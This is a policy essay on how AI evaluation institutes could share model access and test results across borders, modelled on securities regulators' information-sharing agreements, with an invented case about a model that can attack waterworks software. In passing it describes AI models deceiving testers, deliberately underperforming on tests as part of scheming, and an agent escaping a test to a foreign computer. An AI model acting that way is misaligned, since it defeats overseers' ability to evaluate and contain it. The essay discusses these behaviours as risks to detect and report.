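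The Canadian institute's paper for the network, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, makes a case for "maximum transparency", according to UK AISI's summary. Under this approach, evaluators would state clearly what a test was for and how they ran it, so that others can compare and trust the results. They would withhold only sensitive details, such as data on chemical and biological hazards or cyberattacks, and ways of getting round a model's safeguards. This reverses Thurnherr's default for sensitive material, since the evaluator has to justify each omission.

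The disagreement is smaller than the two defaults suggest. Thurnherr already wants to share standards, and the Canadian paper's exceptions would remove some of the most useful details from a report on a model like Mythos. The Canadian paper covers what evaluators disclose about their tests. It does not settle whether another government should receive the withheld details in confidence or run its own tests on the model.

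The best argument for that is what Mythos can do. Its early users had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by late May, ETV Bharat reports, and governments and companies everywhere run much of the same software. A government that learned of a new danger a few weeks before release, rather than at release, could at least decide which systems to repair first. CEPA adds that governments do not want to depend on companies' own claims or on classified American assessments. Thurnherr accepts much of the general case and expects sharing to build trust and reduce duplicated work, but warns that too little duplication could leave everybody relying on the same mistaken test.

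Her worry about leaks is now a weaker argument against giving government agencies access to the model. By June, according to Constantin, Anthropic had let roughly 200 organisations use Mythos Preview, and a well-secured agency seems unlikely to be a greater risk than one more company. The same reasoning doesn't apply to sharing test results. A company that uses Mythos to check its own software learns mainly about that software, while a detailed test report could explain how to make the model attack other organisations' software.

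Thurnherr warned that her conclusions depended on conditions that might not last, and some have already changed. She describes the British and American institutes as both having direct access to leading developers and deciding what to tell the rest, but in September 2026 Britain was asking for access. Researchers at Oxford concluded from the June order that Britain cannot rely on getting it, as reported in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Yet the British institute, with £360 million of government money, is larger and better funded than its American counterpart, which The Star expected to receive about $10 million in 2026. Britain therefore has expertise that the Americans may want, even though it needs access that they control.

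The pair's lead over everyone else has also narrowed, now that ENISA tests some of the same models. If ENISA finds something in Mythos 5 that the British missed, the British will have reason to ask ENISA for the result. The network's new mandate, however, concentrates on the science of measurement, so the network is an even less obvious place to share secret results than it was when Thurnherr wrote.

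She also sorts results by whether an institute shares them before or after "deployment", as if each model had a single release date. Mythos Preview went to about fifty organisations, then to about 200, and never to the general public in that form. Her rule doesn't make clear when a British result on Mythos stops being a pre-release result. An agreement between governments would have to settle this, perhaps by basing confidentiality on what the document contains.

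The developers' power to withdraw their cooperation has changed the least, in Britain at any rate. Thurnherr expected that institutes with the power to compel disclosure would have less need to keep developers happy, but the British institute still tests unreleased models by agreement.

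## Would today's AI institutes pass such a screening?

If IOSCO screened the UK AI Security Institute, it would ask which law lets the institute obtain an unreleased model, and the institute could not cite one. Other institutes would fail on different questions. Nobody has officially put such questions to an AI institute, so the answers below are only an exercise. They are based on statutes and published agreements, as IOSCO's own reviews are, and cover four bodies: the UK institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the EU AI Office and South Korea's AI Safety Institute.

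### Six questions

IOSCO's nine questions include several about trading records and company owners, which an AI institute doesn't need. The rest can be adapted to six:

1. Can the institute obtain a model, or information about it, by law, or only if the developer agrees?
2. May it pass what it obtains to a foreign government?
3. May it help a foreign government when it has no case of its own?
4. Which secrecy or export laws stand in the way?
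5. May it limit what the recipient does with the material?
6. Can it resist demands to disclose what a foreign government has sent it?

IOSCO's concern is that a country's law might restrict the recipient too much. Question 5 covers the opposite risk, because an institute that shares a report on a dangerous model has more reason to worry that the recipient will use it too freely, for example to help a rival developer or plan a cyberattack.

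### What the four institutes can do by law

No Act of Parliament created the British institute, and ministers have renamed it and moved it between departments without legislation. The UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* announced the latest move, to the Cabinet Office. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in British law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that the institute "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to models before release.

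CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a research and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. It cannot order a developer to hand over a model either. Rozen and Godoy report in *Factbox-What we know about US stress tests* that the government's access to unreleased models now extends to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. These are most of the leading American developers, but CEPA describes the policy as voluntary, with the government asking companies to submit their models for review.

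The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models (Article 91). The Commission can also demand access to a model, including its source code, if the documents are not enough to check compliance or if it is investigating a systemic risk (Article 92). A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

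Article 12 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for an AI safety institute whose tasks include international cooperation. Article 40 gives the science ministry, not the institute, the power to demand documents and inspect premises when the ministry learns of a possible breach of certain duties under the Act. IOSCO lets a securities regulator rely on another public body's powers, so this division of labour would not in itself disqualify the institute.

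In the table, "settled" means that the written law gives a reasonably clear answer, even if that answer is no. "Unknown" means that the law is ambiguous or doesn't address the question, or that the answer depends on agreements whose terms are not public.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office | South Korea's AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can it compel access? | Settled: no | Settled: no | Settled: yes for models on the EU market, no for research and testing before that | Settled: no. Its ministry can demand documents if it suspects a breach |
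| 2. May it share with a foreign government? | Unknown: depends on its terms with developers | Settled for trade secrets: only with legal authority or the owner's consent. Unknown for other results | Settled: yes, with foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement. Unknown: whether AI institutes count as regulators | Unknown: the Act mentions cooperation but sets no terms for confidential material |
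| 3. May it help without a case of its own? | Settled: it needs no case, but cannot compel a developer | Settled: it needs no case, but cannot compel a developer | Settled: it needs a ground in EU law to order an evaluation | Settled for compulsion: its ministry needs a suspected breach of Korean law. Unknown for voluntary help |
| 4. What stands in the way? | Duties of confidence, official secrets law and American export orders | The Trade Secrets Act and export controls. Unknown: how an export order would affect sharing between governments | Article 78 and the duty of professional secrecy | Trade-secret and technology-protection laws. Unknown: how they apply to test results |
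| 5. May it limit the recipient's uses? | Unknown: it can ask for limits, but no statute sets them | Unknown: it can ask for limits, but no statute sets them | Settled: it must have a confidentiality arrangement. Unknown: what uses that would allow | Unknown: no specific rule |
| 6. Can it resist demands for disclosure? | Settled: exemptions exist, but the one for foreign governments' information is subject to a public-interest test | Settled for developers' secrets. Unknown for much of what a foreign government might send | Settled: strong exemptions, though EU courts can review their use | Settled: exemptions for diplomatic relations and trade secrets, within limits |

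On a strict reading, none of the four would pass. The EU AI Office comes closest, because it has the power to obtain information and an explicit rule on sharing it with foreign authorities. IOSCO would probably put all four in Appendix B, where it lists members whose law still falls short.

The lack of a case at home matters less for AI institutes than it did for securities regulators, because the British and American institutes test models as research and need not suspect anyone of breaking the law. British policy also favours helping others. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes the prime minister, Andy Burnham, as saying he is opening the institute's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. However, unreleased models, unlike that expertise, do not belong to the institute.

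The AI Office is more constrained, because Article 92 lets it evaluate a model only to check compliance with EU law or investigate systemic risks at Union level. It could not order an evaluation simply because Canada asked. In practice it would often have its own grounds, since a model dangerous enough to concern Canada would probably also concern the EU.

### No right to a model before release

The EU's powers may not satisfy question 1, because Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer places it on the market. A developer that is still testing a model can therefore tell the AI Office to wait, and one that keeps its best model out of Europe may never have to provide it. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through months of negotiation with Anthropic, not through an order under Article 92.

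In securities regulation, the evidence usually exists before anyone asks for it, and brokers have a duty to keep it. In AI testing, the most useful evidence may not exist until an institute runs its own tests, which requires access to the model. A right to documents is therefore a weak substitute for access, but it is still worth having because the developer's own test results may show an institute what to look for. Thurnherr notes that an institute may not know which information to request, so a legal duty on developers to report certain results would be more useful than a general right to ask questions.

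Britain has started to legislate on AI incidents, but that is a separate matter. On 12 October 2026, the government promised to consider stronger protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later, the government tabled an amendment to the bill.

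Commentators disagree about how much the amendment would do. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information about incidents caused by losing control of an AI agent. He reports that the minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what the clause would cover. Smith opposes the clause and Miller, who works for a security company, wants it to go further, so each has a reason to read it that way. But the powers they describe would apply when an essential service uses a model or when an incident occurs, which is normally after the developer has let somebody use the model. Neither writer suggests that the amendment would create a general right to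 test models before release.

The Commons committee's proposal is closer to what a screening would require. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the institute, with power to require independent checks and to delay or prohibit a release. To satisfy question 1, the bill would also have to let the regulator or the institute demand a model before release. If only the regulator had that power, the institute could get models through the regulator, but the bill would have to allow that transfer and let the institute share its results abroad.

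It is less clear that a British law could make an American company comply. The committee observes that the firms behind most of the leading models are based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could address this by making access a condition of selling the model in the United Kingdom. Most developers would probably accept if the test took a few days and the institute could keep their information confidential, but if it took months, some would release their models in Britain late or not at all.

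That drawback is real, but there is little evidence of how large it is. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU. The EU had an AI Act and the United Kingdom did not, so the four-point difference roughly indicates what the Act might have added, but it could equally reflect the EU's data-protection and competition rules. The figures also record only whether a release was late or missing, so they can't show how much a pre-release test would add.

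The EU could close its own gap by amending Article 92 to cover models that developers intend to release in Europe. Congress would have to create a power for CAISI from scratch. That power would matter more than any change in British or European law, because American courts could enforce it against the companies that build most of the leading models.

### Nobody clearly entitled to receive the results

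Suppose an institute has a model and finds that the model can break into a widely used banking system. A different set of rules determines whether the institute may tell a foreign government.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act is the most complete of these confidentiality rules. Its first paragraph requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. The second requires the authorities to request only strictly necessary data, secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. IOSCO's screening has no comparable requirements for cybersecurity or deletion.

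Article 78(5) permits the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities of third countries", meaning countries outside the EU. They may do this only where necessary, in line with international and trade agreements, and under confidentiality arrangements with those authorities that guarantee "an adequate level of confidentiality". The arrangements can be bilateral or multilateral, so a common text signed by many institutes might qualify. It is unclear from the Act whether a non-binding memorandum can provide that guarantee, and a cautious lawyer would also want to see the recipient's secrecy law.

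The harder problem is the word "regulatory", because neither the British institute nor CAISI is a regulator. The Commission could argue that the word covers any public body whose tests inform regulation, but a developer that wanted to stop the exchange could reasonably challenge that reading in the EU's courts. An amendment that added "public bodies responsible for evaluating AI models" would remove the doubt. The British and American legislatures could also solve the problem by making their institutes regulators, though both institutes might then lose some of the goodwill that now gets them access to models.

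In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises it, with penalties that include up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Act makes no exception for friendly governments, so CAISI needs either the developer's consent or a law that permits the disclosure before it can share trade secrets with them. Congress gave the SEC such a law in section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act, and a similar section for CAISI could be a few lines long.

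It would also need an exception from export controls. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the US government lifted its June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 less than three weeks after imposing it. While in force, the order worked like a blocking law. Britain asked for an exemption, but City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* quotes a source who gave the request "zero chance". The British institute had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but that did not earn it an exemption.

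A reviewer who followed IOSCO's method would look at the power to issue such orders, which remains even though this one has ended. As long as the commerce secretary can stop sharing with a letter, the reviewer could not accept an American statement that no law should prevent it. Congress could keep the power and still exempt testing by approved foreign institutes. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race, which is a reason to doubt that the administration would support such an exemption.

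Britain has no general statute on what its institute may send abroad. A department can share information under its ordinary powers if doing so does not break a duty of confidence, the Official Secrets Act or another law. This is flexible, but it gives foreign governments and developers few written rules to check beforehand. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill shows how British ministers might write a more specific rule. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports new commitments that would restrict international sharing under the bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance.

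If Parliament used the same list for test results, it would leave out Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, four of the nine other members of the institutes' network. Such a list is easy to apply and probably reflects where Britain expects secrets to be safe. But a country cannot get onto it by improving its secrecy law, so it would give legislatures no reason to make such improvements, whereas IOSCO's test rewarded Switzerland and Vietnam for making them.

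### What a journalist could ask for

An institute that receives a foreign report has to protect it from domestic demands for disclosure. The British institute is part of a government department, so the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* applies to it. Section 27 exempts confidential information obtained from another state. The department must still weigh the public interest in disclosure, and the requester can take a refusal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal. Both would probably protect a detailed report on how to attack a bank, but the department would find it harder to justify withholding a report that showed ministers had ignored a serious warning.

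Section 41 is stronger in one respect, because it does not use that statutory public-interest test. It protects information the institute received from somebody else if disclosing it would be an actionable breach of confidence. A developer's description of its safeguards fits this well, but the institute's own test results may not, because the institute produced them. For those it may need the exemptions for commercial interests or national security, which do require it to weigh the public interest and so seem to give somewhat weaker protection.

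American law deals with this better, at least for some agreements. Under section 3710a of title 15 of the U.S. Code, a federal laboratory can sign a cooperative research and development agreement with a company. The laboratory may not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information it receives from the company under the agreement. It may also protect results of the joint work that would have been confidential had the company supplied them. This protection covers freedom-of-information requests and can last up to five years, which is a long time for an AI model. CAISI belongs to a federal laboratory and could use such agreements, but the public cannot check which developers have signed one or on what terms.

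Reports from abroad have weaker protection in the United States. Exemption 4 of the American Freedom of Information Act covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and Exemption 1 covers properly classified material. Suppose the British institute sends CAISI an unclassified account of how a model deceived its testers. CAISI could argue that this is commercial information about the developer's product, and might win, but it has no equivalent of section 24(d), which protects what foreign securities regulators send the SEC. Congress could copy section 24(d) almost word for word, replacing the SEC with CAISI and foreign securities authorities with foreign AI institutes.

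The EU's rules give the AI Office stronger grounds for keeping information confidential. Under Regulation 1049/2001, on public access to documents, the Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine international relations or public security, and it does not have to weigh that harm against any other public interest. It must also protect commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A court can still check whether the Commission applied the exceptions properly.

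### Could contracts do the job instead?

A developer might object that none of this legislation is necessary, since the institutes have tested many unreleased models without it. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI worked voluntarily with the British and American institutes in 2025 to find weaknesses in the companies' safeguards, and that developers gave the testers deep access to their systems. Officials with a search warrant might have learned less, because much of this work depends on the developer's engineers explaining how the model operates.

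A binding contract could go further than these voluntary arrangements by requiring the developer to give access a fixed number of days before each release, naming the foreign institutes that may see the results, and limiting how those institutes use them. The developer's consent would normally remove the problem under the American Trade Secrets Act. A contract can also bind a California company to a London institute without a dispute over whether a British statute applies there, and the two sides can sign it in weeks.

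These are strong points, and contracts are probably the best way to settle the details of a test. They also strengthen some of the statutory protections. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential under Exemption 4 at least where its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, which a well-drafted agreement provides.

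But a contract binds only the people who sign it. A British department cannot promise a developer that it will refuse every freedom-of-information request, because the commissioner and the tribunal decide whether an exemption applies. It also cannot promise to withhold a document that a judge orders it to produce for a trial. It can promise only to argue against disclosure, and the MMoU requires no more than that when a regulator receives a legally enforceable demand.

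Governments can also override contracts, including their own. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), Horowitz bought silk from the American government, which then delayed its delivery by placing an embargo on rail shipments of silk. The Supreme Court held that the government did not owe him damages for a "public and general" act taken as a sovereign. An export order addressed to a single AI company might not count as general, so the company or its partners could have a better case than Horowitz. Even so, they would be suing for money long after the model's release.

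English law has a similar rule, and its reach is uncertain. During the First World War, British officials promised the owners of a Swedish ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave port if it carried enough approved cargo, and then refused to let it go. A judge ruled in 1921 that the government could not use a contract to limit its future freedom of action in matters that concern the welfare of the state. The ruling does not free the government from ordinary commercial contracts, but a promise to share findings on a dangerous model with foreign governments is much closer to the promise in the *Amphitrite* case than to a commercial contract.

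A later government may no longer want what an earlier one arranged. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety-test results to the government. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025. The order depended on the president just as today's voluntary programme does, although it was not a contract. Britain's access depends on both AI developers and the US government. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that the institute's latest evaluations followed "work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

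A British statute would not have lifted the American order in June. A legislature can also repeal a statute, but it usually has to do so in public, so foreign governments can read the new text and stop sending reports. Voluntary access can end without notice. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* notes that Anthropic did not explain why it had kept the model from the British institute, and no known agreement required it to give a reason.

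## Which of its rules would work for model access and test results?

Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal to base an agreement between AI institutes on the MMoU, so the argument has to start from the MMoU's text. The closest work is *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024), from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. It proposes that developers tell AI institutes about dangerous abilities as soon as their own tests reveal them, and that the institutes then alert one another. It cites memoranda between the SEC, the FCA and European financial authorities, along with arrangements on nuclear power, disease and policing, as evidence that sensitive information already crosses borders every day, but it does not use the memoranda as a template. The SEC–FCA memorandum it cites concerns supervision, which is closer to AI testing than enforcement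 is, because neither supervisors nor AI testers need a suspect.

Other writers prefer different precedents. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, cite the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, for its role in secure exchange between national financial intelligence units. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) names the same body, along with the UN agencies for telecommunications and civil aviation, as a model for setting standards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests building on the memoranda that AI institutes already have, and says they will need secure systems for sharing. In the United States, the debate about copying securities regulation concerns the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory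 organisation. According to the Cato Institute, a think tank, developers and lawmakers have rallied behind "a FINRA for AI". Such a body would oversee domestic developers but would not set rules for what governments share with each other.

Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of case studies, recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution is the best analogy. That is a good reason to assess the MMoU's rules one at a time.

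### Calder asks about Kestrel

In an invented example, Orrin Labs, a developer in the country of Marenne, plans to release a model called Kestrel on 1 June. In March it lets Marenne's AI institute test the model, and the institute finds that Kestrel can break into Sluicegate, a program that controls pumps at waterworks. The neighbouring country of Calder runs forty waterworks on Sluicegate. Calder's institute has seen Orrin's advertisements for Kestrel but knows nothing about the test results.

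Suppose both institutes have signed a copy of the MMoU with "AI institute" in place of "securities regulator". On 20 April, staff in Calder fill in an adapted version of the standard request form.

| Item on the form | What the Calder institute writes | Is the MMoU's rule enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Orrin will release Kestrel on 1 June; forty waterworks in Calder use Sluicegate | Yes |
| Laws that somebody may have broken | None | No. The MMoU covers only help with enforcing the law |
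| Help wanted | The results of Marenne's cyber tests, including which versions of Sluicegate Kestrel got into and which defences stopped it | Yes, if the results are already in Marenne's files |
| How it will help | The waterworks will know what to repair first | Yes |
| Identifying details | The version of Kestrel, the test dates, and whether its safeguards were on | Yes, with these details in place of account numbers |
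| Uses | Protecting waterworks; no use in attacks or in building other models | No. The permitted uses all concern enforcement |
| Readers | Six named staff and two engineers at the water regulator | No. The form has no such item |
| Storage | A computer with no internet connection; deletion by 1 September | No. The form has no such item |
| Developer's position | Please ask Orrin to mark any trade secrets | No. The developer has no role |
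| Reply | By 4 May, encrypted | Partly. The form has a space for a date, but the MMoU sets no deadline |

Orrin has broken no law, so a literal copy of the MMoU would not cover the request. The institutes would have to specify a different purpose, such as assessing a serious danger to the public.

With that change, the rule on existing files works well, because the Marenne institute already holds a test report. AI institutes have shared test results at least once before. Pistillo and Stix report that the British institute sent the American one its results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the two institutes' 2024 memorandum.

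On 4 May the Marenne institute sends a four-page extract. It lists the versions of Sluicegate that Kestrel got into and the settings that stopped it, but leaves out the commands Kestrel used. American intelligence agencies call such an extract a "tearline", a part of a secret report that gives the substance without the sensitive sources or methods. Pistillo and Stix suggest that AI institutes adopt the practice. The practice suits this case because a waterworks can change a setting without knowing how the attack works. If no known setting stopped Kestrel, Calder's engineers might need the commands themselves to work out a defence.

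### Screening the servers as well as the law

A review like IOSCO's would cover Calder's secrecy law but not the security of its computers. When the information is an attack method, the bigger worry is probably theft by a hacker in another country, whom Calder's penalties for leaks will not deter.

The institutes could add an inspection. LawAI's *International AI Institutions*, a survey of proposals, cites Stewart's suggestion to learn from the International Atomic Energy Agency's advisory missions, which independently assess how prepared a country is for a nuclear programme. A similar mission could spend a week at Calder's institute, check who can open the files and try to break in. Governments may dislike letting foreigners examine their secure networks, and some could rely on existing agreements instead. The EU and the United Kingdom, for example, have an agreement on classified information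 under which each side protects the other's secrets as well as its own, stores them in secure facilities, shows them only to people with security clearance, and needs written approval before passing them on. An institute whose country has no such agreement would need the inspection.

Adan and colleagues propose tiers of membership for the institutes' network. Core members would have full access to shared resources, so they would need strong cybersecurity. Countries with weaker security could join as associates and see only some of the material. This is more lenient than IOSCO's Appendix B, whose members cannot make requests under the MMoU. Calder could receive extracts while it improved its servers, and apply for more access later.

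Inspecting a server costs much more than reading statutes, and it has to be repeated, because a server that was secure in March may not be in December. The institutes should review the law first, because there is little point in testing Calder's server if its defence ministry can legally demand the file.

### Spies and leaks

Calder's intelligence service might well want that file, because other countries use Sluicegate too and a description of how to get into it would be useful against them. Few bank records would tempt a receiving government in this way. Paragraph 10(b) of the MMoU would require Marenne's consent for such a use, but the intelligence service has not signed anything and could easily hide what it did.

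Stricter wording would help a little. The agreement could forbid intelligence and military use, and applicants could explain whether any other agency is entitled to their files, as IOSCO's applicants already do. Marenne can do more by shortening the time the method stays useful. If it tells the maker of Sluicegate about the flaw on the same day that it tells Calder, and the waterworks install a repair, the method will no longer work in most places for spies and criminals who obtain it. This works only if the flaw can be repaired. No software update protects people against a new way of making a pathogen, so an institute that found Kestrel could explain one should leave the explanation out of anything it sends.

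Adan and colleagues suggest that only institutes whose countries already share intelligence should exchange methods for national-security tests. This restriction would do more to keep the methods secure than to reduce the temptation to exploit them. An ally's intelligence service may want a new way to break into foreign computers as much as a rival's does, and the sender would be relying on the ally to use it only against other countries.

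Leaked test results could also help attackers. If somebody leaks the Tarnhow bank records, Tarnhow suffers and the SEC's case may become harder, but a stranger can do little with them. But anybody who reads Kestrel's commands can try them on every waterworks that has not installed the repair, and punishing the leaker would not undo that. The MMoU's promise of "best efforts" to keep information confidential is too weak for such material.

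Pistillo and Stix want reports on more dangerous abilities to get more protection. They would break each dangerous ability into "precursory" abilities that appear earlier. For an AI model that schemes against its developers, an early one is reasoning about the fact that others can affect it, and a much later one is deliberately doing badly in a test. A report on the early ability might need only ordinary precautions, while the institutes might classify a report on the later one. Classification would also make a report easier to withhold from freedom-of-information requests. Pistillo and Stix believe that the British institute probably marks what developers send it as "official-sensitive-commercial", which is the lowest of three British levels, "official", with two warnings added. For sharing abroad, they imagine a marking modelled on the American labels that list which countries may receive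 a document. It would release a document to cleared staff at AI institutes who need to see it.

But classification can keep the information from the people who have to act on it. The engineers at a small waterworks probably have no security clearance. Marenne could classify the full report and leave the four-page extract unclassified, if it writes the extract at the start. If it waits until Calder asks, officials may spend the weeks before release arguing over what to remove.

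### The developer can walk away

The institutes could copy word for word the clause that gives private persons no right to block a request, but it would protect them less than it protects securities regulators. Unless a law compels Orrin to provide its models, it can withhold the next one from the Marenne institute instead of suing to block a request. Adan and colleagues add that companies may be less willing to sign voluntary testing agreements if they know the results will be shared.

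Giving Orrin a veto would keep it cooperative but would also let it suppress the worst findings. It would be better to settle this before testing starts. The contract could list the institutes that may receive results, give Orrin five days to mark trade secrets and correct mistakes, and require that a finding of serious danger go to those institutes even if Orrin objects. Orrin could still refuse to sign, but it would have to decide before anyone knew the results.

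Developers could also gain from an exchange. *Safer together*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that institutes recognise each other's tests so that developers don't have to repeat them in every country. This would save developers work only if they would otherwise face several tests. A company that can already turn down Calder's institute gains little when Calder accepts Marenne's results.

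Sharing information for enforcement, as the MMoU does, could deter developers from cooperating. Pistillo and Stix count it as an advantage that most AI institutes are not regulators, since a company will talk more freely to a body that cannot punish it. The EU AI Office can punish companies, so Pistillo and Stix propose a firewall between its testers and its enforcers, or legal protection for developers that disclose problems. An agreement between institutes could similarly forbid the use of test results against the developer without the consent of the institute that sent them. Paragraph 10(a) of the MMoU, by contrast, lets a regulator use what it receives to sue. The consent rule would be awkward if the report showed that Orrin had lied to a regulator in Calder, because Calder would need Marenne's permission to use the proof.

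### When the national interest covers the whole case

Marenne might refuse Calder's request, for example because its intelligence service has discovered that Kestrel is useful against Sluicegate and doesn't want Sluicegate repaired. An agreement copied from the MMoU would let the Marenne institute cite public interest or essential national interest as grounds for refusing.

Securities regulators can accept this exception because most of their cases are routine. Other governments most want to see test results that reveal a serious danger in an unreleased model, but a serious danger is also the strongest reason to keep results secret. An exception meant for rare cases could therefore apply to most of the important ones.

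Limiting what a refusal can cover would be more realistic than removing the exception, because without the exception governments would refuse to sign or would break their word when it mattered. The MMoU already requires the refusing regulator to give reasons and consult. The institutes could also require a refusing institute to say within three working days whether the other country faces an urgent danger and which systems it should check. Marenne could then withhold its report and still tell Calder to check Sluicegate. This would help where an institute is cautious about sharing details, but no non-binding text could make a government disclose a flaw it wants to stay open.

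The institutes could also publish a yearly count of requests, refusals and delays, without naming countries or models. The count might embarrass a government that refuses every request, and it would give researchers the kind of figures they lack for the MMoU.

### Warnings that nobody asked for

In the Brannock case the SEC saw suspicious purchases on an American market, so it knew to ask about them. The Calder institute knew to ask Marenne about Kestrel only because Orrin had advertised the model. Paragraph 13 of the MMoU, on volunteering information, may therefore be worth more to AI institutes than to securities regulators. Under a similar rule, Marenne should have warned Calder in March.

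"All reasonable efforts" is too loose for this purpose. An official who isn't sure whether a finding matters can wait, and nobody abroad will notice. LawAI suggests two precedents from other fields for early warnings about AI: the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, and the World Health Organization's procedure for declaring an international health emergency. Both attach the warning to a kind of event. The institutes could do the same and list, say, three:

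- a model breaks into a system that other signatories are known to use;
- an AI agent gets out of a test and reaches a computer abroad;
- somebody steals the weights of a model that an institute considers dangerous.

The early-warning pipeline that Pistillo and Stix propose would start sooner, when a model first shows a precursory ability. Calder would gain time but also receive more false alarms, and foreign governments would learn something about Orrin's progress from every alarm. A sensible compromise would be to send early alerts only to institutes that have passed the security inspection, and warnings about actual events to everyone.

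Signatories would also need to agree on what counts as an incident. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots and other AI systems with bodies, calls for common incident categories and cross-border safety notifications, and argues that countries need compatible procedures rather than identical laws. Thurnherr, otherwise cautious about sharing, would let the British and American institutes discuss incident definitions freely with the whole network. She would withhold detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers from the network, because they could help thieves steal a model, but thinks less detailed reports might be safe to share. A first warning can leave such details out. Calder needs to know what happened, which systems are at risk and what to do tonight, and it can ask for the rest later. The agreement should also specify what a recipient may do with a warning, which the EMMoU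 does more clearly than the MMoU.

### Calder asks for the model itself

Marenne's extract doesn't cover the old version of Sluicegate that eleven of Calder's waterworks run, because the Marenne institute never tested it. On 11 May the Calder institute asks to use Kestrel for ten days to test that version itself.

A request for live access to a model differs from a request for a report. When Marenne emails a report, Calder gets a copy that it can read and duplicate as often as it likes, and Marenne can't see who opens it. With live access, the model stays on Orrin's servers and Calder's testers send it tasks over a secure connection. Orrin can cap the number of tasks at, for instance, 20,000, log every task and answer, and revoke access at any moment. Orrin would lose these controls if it sent Calder the model's weights, because Calder could then run its own copy without limit. An agreement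 on access should therefore exclude handing over weights.

In these respects live access is easier to control than a report. But a report contains only what Marenne's testers found, while live access lets Calder's testers ask Kestrel things that nobody in Marenne thought of. They might discover that it can also open the gates of a dam. Revoking their access would then stop further questions, but they would still have their notes and remember how it was done. Metering doesn't help much either, since a single answer may be enough.

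The MMoU's wording does not fit such a discovery. Paragraph 10 limits the use of information that one regulator has "furnished" to another, and paragraph 11(b) protects what a regulator has "received". Calder could argue that it received nothing about the dam, because its own staff made the discovery. The institutes would have to agree that whatever testers produce with the model counts as information received from the host, and that testers must report a serious discovery to the host and the developer at once. That duty would benefit Orrin, which could still change Kestrel before 1 June.

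The logs also create a risk for Calder. To test the old version, Calder's staff have to show Kestrel how their waterworks are set up, so Orrin's logs then contain a guide to Calder's weak points. ENISA faced a similar question when it negotiated with Anthropic over Mythos. Calder could ask Orrin not to keep logs, but then nobody could check whether Calder's testers had misused the model. The Marenne institute could instead store the logs in encrypted form and open them only if it has a stated reason to suspect misuse. Calder would then have to trust the institute, but no longer Orrin's whole staff.

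### Three ways to answer

Marenne can answer Calder in three ways. It can send the results it has, run Calder's test for Calder, or arrange direct access. Each would use different parts of the MMoU.

| Design | In the Kestrel case | MMoU rules it can use | What the institutes must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results only | Marenne sends its report or an extract | Handing over existing files; confidentiality; consent for new uses; unsolicited information | A purpose other than enforcement; security checks; rules for extracts |
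| Tests run by the host | Marenne tries Kestrel on Calder's old version of Sluicegate and sends the outcome | The same rules, plus gathering new information, letting the other side attend and supply questions, and consulting about cost | Everything above; protection for the material Calder sends; a minimum account of how the host ran the test; the developer's agreement to extra tests |
| Direct access | Calder's staff use Kestrel over a secure connection | A written request with a stated purpose; limits on use and disclosure, after redrafting | Metering, logging and grounds for revocation; a rule on discoveries; an inspection of Calder's security; a contract with Orrin; permission under export law |

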